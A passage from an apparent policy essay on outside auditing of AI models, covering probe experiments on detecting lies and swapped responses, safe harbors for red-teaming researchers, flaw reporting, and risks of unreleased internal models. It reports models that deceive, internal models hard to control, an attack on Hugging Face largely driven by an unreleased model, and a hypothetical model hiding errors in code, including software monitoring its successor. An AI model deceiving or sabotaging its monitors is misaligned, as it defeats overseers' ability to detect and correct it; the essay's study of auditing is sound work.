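| Detecting swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 queries per model, but not when the probe saw only answers |
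| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | First hidden layer added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

Ordinary query access was nearly enough to measure discrimination. The measure is the difference between the model's average outputs for two groups, so an auditor mainly needs more outputs. An outsider who suspects that a hiring model disadvantages women may therefore learn more from being allowed more queries than from access to the weights.

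With ordinary access, a probe given only the answers detected swapped responses no better than chance, however many queries it had. This supports the claim that developers can mislead a black-box auditor, at least when they control which answers the auditor receives.

The results on lies were mixed. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A probe with both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. Extra data made up for most of the missing access, and a single layer provided nearly all the benefit of access.

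That could matter for the dispute over trusted partners, because the probes did not require the weights or even the layer's full activations. Goyal and colleagues had averaged the activations over each reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers. A developer could offer such a summary to many more researchers than it would trust with its weights. It would first have to check what the summary revealed about the model's design, and the researchers would need some assurance that the numbers were genuine.

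But the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model deliberately chose a wrong answer for a user who had stated a harmful purpose, the probes did no better than guessing on two of the three models tested. More access and more data sometimes made the scores worse, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training set. So an auditor looking for a new form of deception can't assume that deeper access will reveal it.

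The experiment also made the auditor's job easier than it would be in practice. The probes learned from examples already labeled as honest or dishonest, which a real auditor would rarely have. Many of the reported scores are the best of 64 runs. None of the tasks involved a rare and catastrophic behavior, which a few thousand queries might not elicit even once. On the evidence so far, Casper and colleagues were right that black-box access is insufficient for some audits, but the newer results do not support requiring the deepest access for every audit.

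### Terms of service and account bans

Outsiders can lose their access for running these tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of the research needed to find dangerous flaws, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The rules were meant to stop malicious users, but they also let companies sue researchers or suspend their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research.

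An artist showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses to prevent new accounts, and added penalties for such research to its terms.

A researcher who tests a model through an account they need for other work has a lot to lose if the developer suspends it. Based on discussions among evaluators, Longpre and colleagues reported that some chose less sensitive topics or shared findings only with close contacts. Trusted partners who want to be invited back face a similar pressure, but their contracts at least specify what the developer allows.

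In the US, a company could also sue a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, or under the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits bypassing technical protections. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would try not to suspend their accounts and would give them a fair appeal if it did. Researchers would have to protect users' privacy, avoid damaging systems, and usually keep a flaw confidential for about 90 days after reporting it. The company could not be the sole judge of good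 faith.

This approach judges people by what they did, whereas a trusted partnership vets them before giving them access. The case for vetting is weak for a released model, because malicious users can already query it. Judging people afterwards would be much harder to defend for an unreleased model without safeguards.

### Reporting flaws

A year later, Longpre and 33 coauthors extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. A flaw in one model often exists in others too, but researchers may tell only one company or nobody, as Longpre and Appel explained in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed a standard report describing how to reproduce a flaw and how often it occurs. A coordination center would send the report to every affected company and set a date for telling the public. Companies would pay rewards for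 safety flaws as well as security flaws.

Part of this system now exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One asked for 7 pieces of information and another for 53. After consulting 49 experts, the researchers built an open-source form that lets a researcher send one report to several developers and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. The form makes reporting easier, but a company can still suspend a researcher who uses it.

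### What companies and governments have adopted

Protection for researchers has grown more slowly. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, but it left the scope somewhat unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

HackerOne, which runs rewards programs for people who find security flaws, announced a safe harbor for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith, and to support them if someone else sues them. The scheme is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no leading AI developer that had joined. Anthropic's policy asked researchers not to disclose a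 flaw to the public or a third party without notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

The strongest commitment is in the EU's Code of Practice. Developers that sign it promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on safety, privacy and disclosure. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. However, the developer sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators, so the promise does not protect everyone with an account.

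The security-research group disclose.io reviewed ten bills in seven US states, four of them already law, in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). It found no safe harbor for security researchers who use advanced models, and none of the good-faith clauses covered independent testing. California's SB 53 does let the public report critical safety incidents to the state. At the federal level, the Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but researchers cannot enforce this policy in court, and it does not stop companies from suing them.

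Even a company that wants to permit research may block it by mistake. In October 2026, some people lost their OpenAI accounts for "cyber abuse" after using the company's coding tool to study how their own devices worked, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming. These users were not testing OpenAI's models, but researchers who deliberately send harmful prompts are even more likely to trigger automatic enforcement. A promise not to sue is of little use to these researchers unless they can also recover their accounts quickly.

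### Models the public cannot query

No safe harbor would let the public test a model that a company has not released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources. According to a summary by Faisal (2026) for the technology site Paktechstan, the sources described models that were far more capable than the public ones and had been difficult, sometimes impossible, to control even in internal tests.

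Outsiders cannot check these accounts by querying a chatbot. They can learn little about a stronger model by testing a released one, because the stronger model may have abilities that the released one lacks. Even the same model can pose different risks inside a company, where it may have fewer safeguards and permission to change important software.

Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products based on them, or stop training stronger ones. If companies choose internal use, the public will be able to test a shrinking share of the models that matter most. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face had already shown this, since most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had not released.

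A delayed release causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and on release day an outsider finds that the model sometimes hides errors in the code it writes. The finding would be correct and useful to customers, but the model could already have written six months of the company's code, including the software that monitors its successor.

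The free access provided for in the EU code would not help, because it covers only models on the market. Even an invitation from the developer may not be enough. Goyal and colleagues point out that the three investigators OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved.
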